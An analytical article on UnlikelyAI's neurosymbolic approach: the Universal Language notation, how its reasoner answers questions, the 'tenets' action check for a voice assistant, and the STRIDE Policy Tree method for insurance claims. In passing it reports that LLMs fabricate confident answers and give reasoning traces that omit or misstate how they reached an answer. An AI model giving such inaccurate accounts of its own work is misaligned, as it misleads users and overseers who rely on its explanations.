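# UnlikelyAI's neurosymbolic architecture and its Universal Language

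## The company and the problem it set out to solve

UnlikelyAI is a British artificial intelligence company with staff in London and Cambridge. It builds software for decisions where a wrong answer is expensive, such as whether an insurance policy covers a claim. Computer scientist William Tunstall-Pedoe founded it after selling an earlier company, Evi, to Amazon, which used Evi's technology in the voice assistant Alexa. UnlikelyAI's neurosymbolic approach combines neural models, which learn from data, with symbolic software, which applies explicit rules. The company's most ambitious proposal is Universal Language (UL), a machine-readable language meant to express anything that English can.

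### Two kinds of software

Symbolic software is the ordinary kind, in which a programmer writes rules, the computer applies them to explicit data, and anyone who can read the program can follow each step. A payroll program, for example, produces the same payslip every time from the same hours and tax table, and if the payslip is wrong, a programmer can find and fix the faulty line. Such software copes badly with input that nobody anticipated. In the Royal Society's profile *William Tunstall-Pedoe*, Tunstall-Pedoe gives the example that there are often "literally millions of ways of phrasing a single question". A rule written for "How old is Big Ben?" does not handle "When did they put up that big clock in London?"

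A neural model is a large mathematical formula whose numbers, called weights or parameters, start out random. Training means running examples through the formula and repeatedly adjusting the numbers until the results stop improving. Nobody writes the rules by hand. A large language model (LLM), the kind of neural model behind ChatGPT, has learned from a good part of everything people have written, and it handles odd phrasing with little trouble. But nobody can give it a rule and be sure it will follow it. AIhub's *Relational neurosymbolic Markov models* (2026) gives the example of an LLM that has to plan work for a deadline in two days and produces a schedule with 48-hour days. In a payroll program, a programmer can set the length of a day to 24 hours in one line, and it stays at 24.

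Neurosymbolic AI is any system that combines neural and symbolic methods, and people have combined them in quite different ways. AlphaGeometry, Google DeepMind's program for olympiad geometry problems, has a neural model that proposes constructions and a symbolic engine that derives every step of the proof. Tunstall-Pedoe likes this example, and points out in *Breaking Through AI's Trust Ceiling* that when AlphaGeometry fails, it finds no proof, never a false one. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger (2026) combine the two much more loosely. They wrote a purely symbolic solver for the reasoning test ARC-AGI and pooled it with an existing neural solver. Together, the two solvers scored 31.53% on a contest leaderboard, which Case and Danger report as better than either alone.

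UnlikelyAI wants to build a hybrid that is close to all-purpose, which is much harder than building one for a narrow domain such as geometry or puzzles. The computer scientist William Regli told Scientific American that building an all-purpose hybrid amounts to designing a "two-headed beast".

### From True Knowledge to UnlikelyAI

Tunstall-Pedoe's background was in symbolic AI. In the late 1990s he began building a question-answering system, which became the startup True Knowledge and, from 2012, Evi. The paper *True Knowledge* (Tunstall-Pedoe, 2010) describes how the system stored everything as "facts", each a named relation between two named things. For example, the relation "is located in" connects Big Ben to London. About 1,500 inference rules generated further facts on demand, so the software could derive that Big Ben is in the UK from the facts that Big Ben is in London and London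 is in the UK.

About 1,200 templates turned English questions into queries. "What is the capital of France?" produced two candidate queries because "France" can also mean the national football team. The software discarded the football query because only governed areas have capitals. It also recorded the rules and facts it used, so it could print an explanation with the answer.

The system already had much of UnlikelyAI's later programme: meaning in explicit form, rules that run over it, and a record of the steps. The difficulty of answering a wide range of questions was also already apparent. By February 2010 the system held 240 million facts about 8 million things, on top of a hand-built hierarchy of more than 20,000 classes. Tunstall-Pedoe estimated that it could answer about 17% of the questions that come up in daily life and that a person could answer by looking online. No benchmark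 for such questions existed, so he pieced together a substitute with what he called "some guesswork", and the figure counts all questions answered, whether or not the answers were correct. He reckoned that more facts would let the system answer another 36%, and more templates and rules roughly another 20%. The remaining quarter or so needed new technology or prewritten text.

Language was a bottleneck in a second way, because most of the missing facts were written in prose. The company tried to extract them from web pages automatically. Its software simplified "David Letterman is also a television and film producer" into two statements, one of which was "David Letterman is a television". The inference rules caught this error because a person can't be a television. Extraction eventually reached 98% accuracy, but only with filters that discarded nearly every sentence.

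Amazon bought Evi in 2012, and the Royal Academy of Engineering's *William Tunstall-Pedoe FREng* credits Evi's software as the basis for Alexa. Amazon also acquired at least some of the design. It holds the patent *Enhanced knowledge repository* (2016), which lists Tunstall-Pedoe as the inventor and covers storing knowledge in a structured format "that encodes meaning". A second attempt at the same idea would presumably need a different approach.

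He left Amazon in 2016 and founded UnlikelyAI in 2018, according to The Decoder's *Alexa co-inventor gets $20 million for his AI startup Unlikely AI*, or in 2019, according to Butcher (2024), *Alexa co-creator gives first glimpse of Unlikely AI's tech strategy*. The first product was a crossword app. UKTN's *Alexa developer raises £17m for Unlikely AI startup* describes it as a showcase for an AI called Ross, which solved cryptic clues and explained them. The app is a small example of what the company wanted to achieve. A cryptic clue contains wordplay that leads to the answer, so a solver can use the explanation to check the answer without trusting its source.

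In September 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT, the company raised $20 million. Tunstall-Pedoe told Turner (2022), in *One of the chief brains behind Amazon Alexa*, that the whole field was "locked onto a path" of large neural networks, and he doubted that they would lead to general intelligence. Many language-processing researchers also had doubts about relying on scale. In a survey cited by The Decoder, only 17% believed that making models bigger could solve almost every important problem in their field, and 72% thought the field was too focused on scale.

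The company did not disclose what the alternative was until July 2024, when Tunstall-Pedoe told Butcher that it was neurosymbolic. In 2022 he had talked about general intelligence, but in 2024 he emphasized a "trustworthy" platform that would deal with hallucination and inaccuracy. LLMs had meanwhile eased the old bottleneck of translating prose into symbols, which earlier projects had to do by hand. In his second essay, he argues that LLMs now make this translation possible at scale.

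### The argument of "The Trust Ceiling"

Tunstall-Pedoe makes his full case against relying on neural models alone in *The Trust Ceiling* (2026), the first of two companion essays. (The essay is undated, but it refers to a paper the company presented at a workshop of ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference.) The ceiling is a limit on how much work organisations will hand over to AI, however capable it gets. He claims that this limit holds back "trillions of dollars" of value, but gives no calculation for the figure.

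He calls a system "trustworthy" if it has the properties that justify relying on it. People's willingness to rely on it is not enough, because they also rely on things they shouldn't. A trustworthy system is right and gives the same answer to the same question, and a person can find out where an answer came from, which rules governed it and how to contest it. He thinks neural models fail this standard in four ways.

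Neural models have a permanent error rate. A benchmark score that climbs from 87.3% to 89.2% counts as a breakthrough, even though the model is still wrong more than one time in ten. Researchers call a benchmark "saturated" when scores reach the mid-90s, then move on to a harder one. When payroll software produces a wrong payslip, it has a bug that someone can fix for good. A neural model is an approximation, so there is no faulty line of code to find.

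LLMs also hallucinate, producing fluent falsehoods. Training makes an LLM good at continuing a text plausibly, and it does so even when it lacks the answer. Tunstall-Pedoe cites OpenAI researchers who found that some factual error is statistically inevitable in next-word prediction, and that training and testing make the problem worse by rewarding confident guesses over admissions of uncertainty. He grants that teaching models to answer "I don't know" more often helps, but the choice of when to abstain is also a statistical guess.

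His third complaint is that nobody can explain why a neural model gave a particular answer. Many LLMs write out a reasoning trace before they answer, but the trace may have little to do with how they reached the answer. The evidence supports him. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) cites findings that reasoning models often leave out factors they used, and sometimes settle on an answer before generating much of the reasoning.

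Whether the network itself is unreadable is more contested. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) describes a dispute between Nick Cammarata of Goodfire and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. Cammarata helped establish the view that neural networks are black boxes but now holds that most neurons are readable, and Nanda disagrees. Even if Cammarata is right, a claims handler would still need a short list of the facts that decided the case, and a set of readable neurons is far from that.

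Finally, neural models are inconsistent and can give contradictory answers to the same question. Part of this is deliberate randomness, which engineers can switch off, but Tunstall-Pedoe adds that even then a trivial rewording can change the output. This sensitivity to wording is harder to fix, and symbolic software does not automatically avoid it. Two wordings of a question get the same symbolic answer only if they have first been translated into the same symbols, and in a neurosymbolic system a neural model usually does that translation.

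### People make mistakes too

One reply is that people make errors too, and organisations cope with them through review, audit and escalation, so they could do the same with an AI.

Tunstall-Pedoe answers that those arrangements depend on what human error is like. An employee who gets something wrong was usually trying to get it right, and making up an answer would be misconduct. Human mistakes cluster where the work is hard, so a reviewer knows where to look. An employee can answer questions about their reasoning, often knows when a task is beyond them, and learns from the mistake. He argues that the opposite is true of neural models. Their typical failure is to make up an answer and present it confidently. They get trivial tasks wrong and hard ones right, their explanations are "stories told after the fact", and they repeat the same error indefinitely.

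The point about explanation is shakier than some of the others, because people don't have access to their own machinery either. When someone explains a remark, they give reasons that fit the subject and report nothing about their neurons, and *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) draws this parallel with LLMs. Crooked Timber's *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* likewise notes that human minds are often opaque to each other and to themselves. If explaining an answer after the fact rules out the model, it also rules out a human claims handler. We can instead ask a colleague to show how they got the answer in enough detail for someone else to reproduce it, and Berthold (2026) thinks trust in AI will have to come the same way. Such working can be checked without looking inside a brain or a network.

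The complaint about repeated errors is in tension with the complaint about inconsistency. Testers can find an error that recurs indefinitely, count it and send it to a human. Both complaints could be true at once, since a model might fail unpredictably on some type of question one time in twenty. But a reviewer would then need to know the type of question, which testing can reveal.

His strongest point is about where errors fall. If a model makes mistakes on cases that look easy, a reviewer who concentrates on the cases that look hard will miss them. He adds that people adjust badly to this, either abandoning an algorithm after one visible mistake or getting used to it and no longer checking. The worry is serious, but it is an empirical claim that could hold for some models and tasks and not others.

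### From "never zero" to "cannot be trusted"

Earlier in the essay, Tunstall-Pedoe makes his most doubtful inference, that nobody can trust a system whose error rate never reaches zero. "So long as any answer might plausibly be fabricated, every answer must be checked," he writes.

Whether a system's answers are worth checking depends on the cost of a mistake as well as the error rate. If a system gives a wrong answer with probability *p*, a wrong answer costs *L*, and a check that catches any error costs *c*, then checking pays only when *p* × *L* is greater than *c*. As an invented example, suppose *p* is one in a thousand. If a mistake costs £500, the expected loss per answer is 50 pence, so a £5 check is a waste of money. If a mistake costs £1 million, the expected loss is £1,000, and the same check is well worth paying for.

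Tunstall-Pedoe warns that at scale a tiny error rate becomes a "torrent of bad results", but scale doesn't settle the question either, because the people now doing the job also make mistakes. An error rate of one in a thousand means a thousand mistakes in a million decisions. If people get one in a hundred wrong, they would make ten thousand mistakes in the same million.

People routinely rely on imperfect things. Drivers don't expect a car to handle every situation flawlessly, but they do expect to understand its limits and to get a warning when something is wrong, a comparison made on the website of techUK (2025), a British technology trade body. Highfield (2026), in *How Science Works*, mentions weather forecasts, which come with probabilities, and experimental results, which come with error bars.

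However, someone can use a 30% chance of rain tomorrow to decide whether to take an umbrella, while the user of an LLM can't tell from an average error rate of 1% whether the answer on the screen is one of the bad ones. Methods for estimating the uncertainty of individual answers are at an early stage. Highfield describes a 2026 preprint by Peter Coveney and Wouter Edeling that presents a way to estimate how uncertainty in a network's weights affects some of its predictions, but he adds that nobody has yet shown that it detects hallucinations in a chatbot.

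Tunstall-Pedoe supplies most of a better argument. He concedes that some applications can tolerate errors. He says that trust in high-stakes work depends on "tail risk", meaning the rare and very damaging mistake, and that well-judged trust requires errors people can anticipate and see. The combined argument is that relying on a system is reasonable when its users can tell roughly where it goes wrong and can bear the consequences, and that neural models in high-stakes work often fail this test. This is plausible, and it doesn't need the premise about zero.

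He comes closest to this version in the companion essay, where he answers the objection that models keep getting better. In 2025 general-purpose models reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, and he replies that the medals counted only because expert examiners had verified every line of the written proofs. A machine, by contrast, can check a symbolic derivation. This is a good reply, but it is an argument for checkable output, and symbolic reasoning is only one way to get that. A machine can also check a proof that a neural model writes in a formal language. Insurance claims have no ready-made proof checker, so somebody has to build the equivalent.

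Tunstall-Pedoe's better argument is that mistakes are easier to find and correct once the meaning of a document is in symbolic form, and this is what he needs to show. He cannot argue that any error rate above zero disqualifies a system, because that would disqualify his own. UnlikelyAI's current method, STRIDE, uses neural models to translate documents into symbols, and he accepts that the translation can go wrong. True Knowledge's store was thoroughly symbolic, but the web extraction that fed it was 98% accurate, so one extracted fact in fifty was wrong.

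## Universal Language: its grammar and how it answers questions

True Knowledge stored each fact as a relation between two things. Universal Language (UL) also represents meaning explicitly, but UL statements can be nested inside one another to any depth. The fullest public description is a US patent application, *Computer Implemented Method for the Automated Analysis or Use of Data* (2023). A granted patent with the same title, by Tunstall-Pedoe, Curran and colleagues (2024), lists a first British filing in August 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT.

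A patent application describes what an invention could look like, which may differ from what the company runs today. The inventors write about "examples" throughout and concede that these may fall short of UL's full aim. In *Breaking Through AI's Trust Ceiling*, Tunstall-Pedoe writes that UnlikelyAI has built a reasoning engine for UL and run it at scale, but that the work so far "proved the foundations rather than finished the building".

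### Identifiers and brackets

The smallest unit of UL is the semantic node, an identifier that stands for one thing. Anything can have a node, including a person, a web page, a database row, or the relation between a thing and its class. The identifier is normally a 128-bit number. In the application, c092849c-80ed-4a69-9a4e-2704780f0cea stands for a pen that people write with, and a different number stands for a pen that holds farm animals. Because each sense has its own number, readers don't have to work out the meaning from context, as they do with the English word "pen".

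The entire grammar of the Universal Language is that a passage is a 128-bit identifier, text in double quotes, or a group of passages in round brackets. Quoted text stands only for its own characters, so "sangria" in quotes means the seven letters, not the drink. Bracketed groups can contain other bracketed groups, so a passage can be as short as one node or as long as a book.

Nobody wants to read 128-bit numbers, so the inventors display nodes under English nicknames. "Brie is a creamy, French cheese" then looks like this:

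`(IsA Brie (Cheese (Creamy French)))`

The expression is easiest to read from the inside out. Creamy and French are attributes, and two attributes in brackets make a new attribute that requires both. Cheese is a class, and a class bracketed with an attribute makes a narrower class, here creamy French cheeses. IsA combines a thing and a class into a statement that the thing belongs to the class.

The brackets also settle which words go together. In English, a "French cheese shop" could be a shop that sells French cheese or a cheese shop in France. Anyone who writes the phrase in UL has to group "French" with either "cheese" or "shop".

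A translator has to resolve a sentence's ambiguity before writing it in UL. In one of the inventors' examples, "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", "they" could be either group, so the translator has to work out who was afraid. If the translator picks the demonstrators, the UL passage will be unambiguous but probably wrong.

The Universal Language can also express the same meaning in more than one way. Elsewhere in the application, the sentence about Brie appears as `(IsA Brie ((Cheese French) Creamy))`, which first forms the class of French cheeses and then narrows it to the creamy ones. A person can see that the two passages are equivalent, but software that compares them node by node will treat them as different unless it has a rule for converting one into the other.

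### Agreeing on identifiers

Anyone can create a node by picking a random number, without needing a central registry. The standard format leaves 122 of the 128 bits random, which gives about 5 × 10³⁶ possibilities, so two people will practically never pick the same number by accident.

If two users adopt the same identifier, they must mean the same thing by it, but two users may also invent different identifiers for one thing. This matters a great deal for the vision in Tunstall-Pedoe's essay, where a symbol for the River Thames has the same meaning in every database, and anything one system records is immediately useful to all the others.

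The inventors propose a matching service. A user sends a description, and the service compares it with existing nodes and returns a shared identifier if the match is probable enough (0.999, for example). Suppose the description is of a William MacDonald, born in Ireland on 2 April 1953. Tens of thousands of people share that date of birth, but very few also share the name and country. The service can't just multiply the probabilities, because some clues overlap. For example, if the description already includes the first name Jane, being told that the person is female adds almost no information.

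So the symbolic system includes a statistical guess. Even if the probabilities are accurate, a match that just reaches 0.999 has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong. A wrong match puts two people's facts under one identifier, and later deductions can mix them up.

### One notation for facts, questions and rules

UL uses the same grammar for everything. In these examples X and Y are unknowns, like letters in algebra.

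| Kind of passage | In UL | In English |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | `((Not IsA) Bat Bird)` | A bat is not a bird. |
| Question | `((Question X) (IsA X (Cheese Creamy)))` | Which cheeses are creamy? |
| Yes/no question | `((Question) (HasAttribute Cheddar Creamy))` | Is Cheddar creamy? |
| Rule | `(ConsequenceOf (IsA X (Cheese Hard)) ((Not HasAttribute) X Creamy))` | If X is a hard cheese, X is not creamy. |
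| Validity check | `(Validation (IsA X Y) (IsA Y Class))` | In "X is a Y", Y must be a class. |

Question, ConsequenceOf and Validation are ordinary nodes with no special punctuation, so one program can store, search and process all five kinds of passage. A rule can carry its own source and date, as a fact can, because any passage can sit inside a larger passage about it.

The validity checks are meant to catch nonsense such as `(IsA Brie GatwickAirport)`, which obeys the grammar but means nothing, since Gatwick Airport isn't a class. In the more lenient version the inventors describe, the software rejects the passage only if it can prove that Gatwick Airport is not a class. If the store has no information either way, the software accepts the passage.

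A valid UL passage can also be false, as an error in the application shows. The application illustrates how UL handles dates with a passage translated as Joe Biden holding the office of US president on 23 July 2021, but the printed passage has the node GeorgeWBush instead of one for Biden. The passage is well formed, so a check on its form would not catch the mistake.

The novelty of the shared notation is disputed. Prosecution Insights' *Computer Implemented Method for the Automated Analysis or Use of Data* (2026) reproduces a US patent examiner's rejection of a related UnlikelyAI application. The examiner found the shared syntax and the explained reasoning obvious from two earlier patent applications, one of them Tunstall-Pedoe's own. UnlikelyAI had argued that his earlier system only explained conclusions and did no reasoning, but the examiner disagreed. The rejection is not final, and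 the company already holds a patent whose first claim covers a shared syntax for facts, queries and rules. The dispute suggests that UL is closely related to True Knowledge, but it has no bearing on whether UL works.

### Calling outside code

Some facts are too numerous to store as passages, such as which number is larger in every possible pair. UL handles these with computation units, which are nodes that stand for pieces of ordinary code. For addition, one passage names the two inputs, others describe the questions the unit can answer, and another gives the location of the code. The code can be a Java program, a script in the language Lua, or a service at a web address. A unit can also do something physical, such as turn on a light.

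One of the longer examples combines facts, rules and code. A recruitment program has to decide whether seven years' experience of the programming language C++ satisfies a requirement for five years in a major object-oriented language. It reaches "yes" using six stored facts, ten rules and one computation unit, which checks that 7 is at least 5. One rule is that programming in a language is an activity. The match is impressive because the experience and the requirement have no keywords in common, but someone or something had to supply all ten rules first.

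### How the software answers a question

The software takes the passages in a question one at a time and looks for values of the unknowns that make each of them true. It has three ways to do this:

- It searches the store for a passage with the same structure and the same nodes, apart from the unknowns.
- It looks for a computation unit whose description fits, and runs the code.
- It looks for a rule whose "then" part fits, and treats the "if" part as a new set of questions.

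Computer scientists call the last method backward chaining because it starts from the desired conclusion and works back towards stored facts. The software answers each new question with the same three methods, so one question can grow into a large tree of questions.

The inventors work through the request "List French cheeses", which in UL is `((Question X) (IsA X (Cheese French)))`. Apart from three passages that declare X, A and B to be unknowns, the store contains only this:

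| Stored passage | In English |
|---|---|
| `(IsA Cheddar Cheese)` | Cheddar is a cheese. |
| `(IsA Brie Cheese)` | Brie is a cheese. |
| `(OriginatesFrom Brie France)` | Brie comes from France. |
| `(ConsequenceOf (OriginatesFrom X France) (HasAttribute X French))` | If X comes from France, X is French. |
| `(ConsequenceOf ((IsA X A)(HasAttribute X B)) (IsA X (A B)))` | If X is an A and X has attribute B, X is an A with attribute B. |

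1. No stored fact has the form `(IsA X (Cheese French))`, and no computation unit applies. The "then" part of the last rule does fit, if A is Cheese and B is French. The software now needs an X that is a cheese and is French.
2. `(IsA X Cheese)` matches two stored facts, so the candidates are Brie and Cheddar.
3. The store has no passage stating that Brie is French, but the other rule would establish it if Brie came from France. That fact is in the store, so Brie qualifies.
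4. For Cheddar, the same rule leads to `(OriginatesFrom Cheddar France)`. The software can't find this or derive it, so Cheddar drops out.

The answer is Brie. The software also prints the support for it, shown here with English on the right:

```
(IsA Brie (Cheese French))                 Brie is a French cheese, because
    Known: (IsA Brie Cheese)               Brie is a cheese (stored), and
    (HasAttribute Brie French)             Brie is French, because
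        Known: (OriginatesFrom Brie France)    it comes from France (stored)
```

These lines are the steps the software actually took, unlike many LLM reasoning traces. However, Tunstall-Pedoe promises a chain that includes the rules, the sources of the facts and how trustworthy each source was. The Brie printout includes the facts but omits the two rules and the sources. Another printout in the application, about Gatwick Airport, does include the rules, so the missing rules are easy to add.

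### "Is Cheddar French?"

For a yes/no question, the software first tries to prove the statement. If that fails, it tries to prove its negation. If both attempts fail, it returns "don't know".

Suppose someone uses the same small store to ask whether Cheddar is French. The software can't establish that Cheddar comes from France, which it would need for a "yes", so it tries to prove that Cheddar is not French. No stored fact or rule leads to that conclusion either, so it answers "don't know". Adding the fact that Cheddar comes from England wouldn't change the answer unless the store also had a rule such as "if X comes from England, X is not French". In the inventors' own example, the software answers "no" to "Is Cheddar creamy?" because the store records that Cheddar is a hard cheese and has the rule that hard cheeses aren't creamy.

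"Don't know" is a good answer here. Many ordinary databases treat missing facts as false, so they would return "no". That happens to be right for Cheddar, but it would be wrong for a French cheese that nobody had entered yet.

Lists are less safe. When the software lists French cheeses, it leaves out Cheddar because it couldn't prove that Cheddar is French, and it leaves out Camembert because the store contains nothing about it. The user sees only "Brie", with no sign that anything is uncertain or missing.

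### Tenets

How the software treats missing facts matters more when it has to act. The inventors describe a voice assistant, nicknamed Brian, that chooses its actions according to "tenets", which are goals and prohibitions written in UL. Their sample list has eleven, including "Try to maximise the happiness of your users" and "Do not take actions that might lead to human death". One component proposes actions that serve the goals. Another checks each proposal by running the query "Does this action violate this tenet?" through the same question-answering software.

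In one example, a user asks Brian how to poison a spouse. The software derives that a spouse is a human, that poisoning can kill, and that giving instructions for an act has the same possible consequences as the act. Answering could therefore lead to a death, so Brian refuses. It can print the whole chain of reasoning on request. Users can read a tenet, and the designers can change it without rewriting the rest of the program.

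The check's weakness is that Brian goes ahead when the result is "don't know", so a missing fact counts as permission. All the rules that the inventors print for this check conclude that an action violates a tenet, and none concludes that an action complies. When a user asks "What is 2+2?", the software can't prove a violation and, with those rules, can't prove compliance either. Brian answers anyway, because otherwise it would refuse nearly everything. In another example, Brian refuses to play an explicit song while a child is in the room. As the inventors note, this works only if the software has a record of which songs are explicit or some way to find out, and without either, Brian would play the song.

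In his essay, Tunstall-Pedoe envisages a higher standard, under which systems must demonstrate that a proposed action complies with the rules, "in a chain anyone can check". To meet it, the software would have to prove compliance, which is much stronger than failing to find a violation. It is fairly easy to prove that a song is on an approved list, but much harder to prove that an action can't lead to anyone's death.

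### Is the search complete?

Tunstall-Pedoe contrasts UL with the usual way of giving an LLM access to documents, which is to retrieve the passages most similar to the question. This is unreliable because the most similar passage may not contain the answer. He writes of UL that "If the knowledge is present, it is found and complete".

The design in the patent application doesn't guarantee this. To keep response times down, the software can limit how many rules it applies in sequence, the number of subqueries, or both. In the Gatwick example, the store records that Gatwick is an international airport, that international airports are airports, and that airports are aerodromes. To conclude that Gatwick is an aerodrome, the software has to apply the same rule twice. With a limit of one, it would find nothing, even though the store contains the rule and all the necessary facts. A real limit would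 presumably be higher, but a long enough chain would still exceed it.

As a partial remedy, the inventors propose that the software can work on common questions when no user is waiting, with a much higher limit, and save the results. This improves the answers but makes them less consistent, and consistency is one of the main things symbolic software is supposed to provide. Someone could ask the same question on Monday and Tuesday and get different answers even though the underlying facts hadn't changed.

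Equivalent wordings can lead to missed answers even when the search has no limit. Suppose the store has only the second version of the Brie sentence, `(IsA Brie ((Cheese French) Creamy))`, and the two rules from the cheese example, and a user asks for anything that fits `(IsA X (Cheese (Creamy French)))`. The software finds no match, because those rules can't take the stored class apart and regroup it. Someone could add a rule that does, and the inventors' software evidently has one for two different ways of writing "not", but somebody has to notice each gap first. Given enough time, a thorough search finds whatever follows from the stored passages by the stored rules, but that can be much less than what a person would say the store contains.

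The limits are needed for more than speed. Tunstall-Pedoe objects to LLMs that solve problems by writing code, because code can express any computation, and in general nobody can certify that a program is correct or that it will ever finish. UL's rules have unknowns and nested terms, like those of the logic programming language Prolog, and such rules can also express any computation, so no search procedure can both find every answer they imply and always stop. A depth limit makes the software stop but causes it to miss some answers.

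The same objection applies more directly to computation units, since they are Java or Lua code. He can reasonably reply that his complaint is about an LLM that writes a new program for each query, so nobody tests the same program twice, while engineers can write an addition unit once and test it for years. Still, when a line in an explanation begins with "Computed", the reader has to trust the code, because the explanation doesn't show what the code did.

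### False premises

Tunstall-Pedoe's strongest claim is that in a symbolic reasoner "hallucination is not a code path". He writes that if the knowledge needed for an answer is missing, "there is no mechanism by which anything incorrect can be generated".

If the cheese store contained the false passage `(OriginatesFrom Cheddar France)` and still lacked Cheddar's true origin, the software would answer that Cheddar is French. It would also print a derivation in which every step is correct except the stored fact it rests on. The inventors' example excludes this case by assuming that the store is "believed to only contain true factual statements".

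A rule that is usually true can do the same damage. In the recruitment example, the software infers that a candidate is fluent in Portuguese because she went to high school in Brazil. That is a sensible guess, but a pupil at an English-language international school in São Paulo might speak very little Portuguese. A recruiter would see a confident match with a tidy explanation, though the explanation mentions the school, so an attentive recruiter could spot the weak step.

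The yes/no procedure can also miss contradictions, although Tunstall-Pedoe writes that a disagreement between two sources is visible because both refer to the same symbol. The software looks for a disproof only after it has failed to find a proof. If the store supports both "Cheddar is French" and "Cheddar is not French", the software answers "yes" without running the search that would reveal the conflict.

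The inventors expect some bad passages, since they want to accept material from sources of low or unknown quality without a person checking all of it. A new passage from an ordinary user starts with a low trust score. The software tries the passage on test questions with known answers and collects feedback from users. It then raises or lowers the score of every passage that contributed to a result, depending on whether the result was good. A true passage can lose trust for a while because it was used alongside a false one, and a false passage can remain until enough evidence accumulates against it. This may well be a sensible way to run a very large store, but the software relies on a statistical estimate of which passages are true.

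Answers produced with UL can still be wrong. If the software works as described, though, every answer follows from stored passages and the outputs of known code, so an error can be traced to a particular fact, rule or computation. The software also records which saved results depend on which passages, so when someone corrects the false origin of Cheddar, it can delete every saved conclusion that relied on it.

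## How documents are turned into decisions that can be explained

The inventors designed UL to represent any meaning. UnlikelyAI's commercial work is narrower. It turns one kind of document, such as an insurance policy, into a symbolic form suited to one kind of question. The company calls the method STRIDE, for Semantic TRanslation Into Deterministic Execution. A neural model translates the document, and symbolic software then directs the reasoning.

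### Who controls the steps

Most AI companies already combine LLMs with ordinary software. In *Breaking Through AI's Trust Ceiling*, Tunstall-Pedoe discusses the usual ways to do this. An LLM can call a tool such as a calculator, write a short program for the computer to run, or retrieve records from a database and base its answer on them. The calculator adds correctly, the program runs exactly as written, and the database returns exact records. But the LLM chooses the tool and its inputs, writes the program or the query, and interprets the results.

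Even if every tool worked perfectly, an LLM handling a burst-pipe claim this way might search the policy for clauses about water damage, miss a clause about empty homes twelve pages later, and use a calculator to work out a payment that the insurer doesn't owe.

Tunstall-Pedoe calls such systems "chains of guesses" because their errors compound. If a task takes 20 steps and the LLM gets each one right 99% of the time, it gets all 20 right only about 82% of the time. This estimate is pessimistic because an LLM can detect a failed step and retry it, and companies add checks. He accepts that the checks help, but fixed rules catch only the failures somebody anticipated, a second LLM's check is also a guess, and human review brings back the labour the system was supposed to save. All of these checks add to the cost of every query.

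In STRIDE, symbolic software determines which question comes next and what follows from the answer. A neural model may answer some of the questions, but it can't skip any or add steps.

UnlikelyAI has also patented looser combinations, in which the LLM still writes the answer. *Computer implemented methods for the automated analysis or use of data* (Tunstall-Pedoe, Heywood and colleagues, 2024) describes software that uses UL to give an LLM extra context before it writes. It also describes the reverse, in which the LLM writes first and the software analyses the text to give the user an improved version. Either might make an LLM more accurate, but Tunstall-Pedoe complains that LLMs with access to a database can hallucinate "over perfectly good data", and the same could happen with context from UL. Checking the output afterwards could catch such errors, but only in statements that the software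 can translate correctly into UL and has facts about.

### Translate once, use many times

In STRIDE's first step, ingestion, a neural model reads a source document and produces a semantic artifact, a constrained symbolic form of the document's meaning. The company then validates the artifact against the original with automated checks and test examples before it is used on real cases. Symbolic software can then apply the artifact to each case that comes in.

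The translation is itself neural, so it can introduce errors at the start. Tunstall-Pedoe replies that ingestion happens once, so the company can afford to check it thoroughly. An insurer might evaluate tens of thousands of claims against a policy before the wording changes. In a hypothetical case where lawyers charge £20,000 to check the translation and the insurer uses it for 40,000 claims, the check costs 50 pence per claim. No lawyer would review 40,000 separate LLM answers at that price. The saving disappears for a contract that somebody consults only twice, and Tunstall-Pedoe says the method fits best where "knowledge outlives the queries made against it".

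He adds that an artifact is easier to check than program code, because its parts correspond to parts of the document. A reviewer can compare a clause with its symbolic version.

### A small Policy Tree

The artifact for insurance policies and regulations is the Policy Tree, which holds the logical structure of the rules. Its branches end in leaf questions, each of which asks for one bounded fact. Take an invented rule for home insurance: "We cover accidental damage that happens within the policy dates, unless wear caused it or the home had stood empty for more than 30 days." As a tree, it has four leaf questions:

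```
The claim is covered if all four answers match:
    1. Was the damage accidental?                         yes
    2. Did it happen within the policy dates?             yes
    3. Did wear cause it?                                 no
    4. Had the home stood empty for more than 30 days?    no
```

Now suppose a pipe freezes and bursts while the owners are away, and brings down a ceiling. The date is within the policy period, and a plumber reports that the pipe was in good condition. The first three answers are therefore yes, yes and no. But the insurer doesn't know how long the home was empty, so the fourth answer is "unknown".

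Tunstall-Pedoe says that any leaf question can have this answer, but not exactly how the software combines it with the others. The standard method, three-valued logic, depends on whether the missing answer could change the verdict:

| Accidental? | Within dates? | Wear? | Empty over 30 days? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | no | covered |
| yes | yes | no | unknown | unknown |
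| yes | no | no | unknown | not covered |
| unknown | yes | yes | unknown | not covered |

In the second row, the verdict on the burst pipe is unknown, and the insurer can see that the only missing fact is how long the home was empty. If the owners left 19 days before the pipe burst, the claim is covered. In the third row, the damage happened outside the policy dates, so the insurer doesn't need to ask how long the home was empty.

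This uses "don't know" better than the voice assistant Brian does, which goes ahead with an action when it can't prove that the action breaks a rule. An insurer could make the same mistake by assuming that an exclusion doesn't apply whenever the facts are missing.

A tree this small is also easy to test. Four questions with three possible answers each give 81 combinations, all of which a reviewer could check in an afternoon. Thirty leaf questions would give about 200 trillion, so the reviewer would have to compare the tree with the policy branch by branch and test a sample. Tunstall-Pedoe objects that testing code only samples its behaviour. Testing a large tree with examples has the same limitation, but comparing it with the policy branch by branch is still much easier than proving a program correct.

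Testing combinations also won't reveal a missing clause. If the neural model left out the exclusion for empty homes, the tree would have three leaf questions and 27 combinations, and all the verdicts would look sensible. To find the omission, someone has to check the policy's clauses against the tree.

### The logic is guaranteed, the verdict isn't

The four answers fully determine the tree's verdict. But if a neural model gets those answers from letters, photographs and a plumber's report, some of them will be wrong. Suppose it answers each leaf question correctly 98% of the time and its errors are independent. The chance that all four answers are right is then 0.98⁴, or about 92%.

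The errors would not fall evenly. A valid claim needs all four answers to be right, so if every mistake is a wrong "yes" or "no", the software would refuse about 8% of valid claims. A claim that fails on exactly one condition gets through only if the model gets that question wrong and the other three right, which happens about 2% of the time. So the customer suffers from the errors more often than the insurer does, and longer rules make it worse. With twenty conditions of this kind, the software would refuse a third of valid claims. (If errors cluster, for example because one misread letter spoils several answers, the numbers improve somewhat.)

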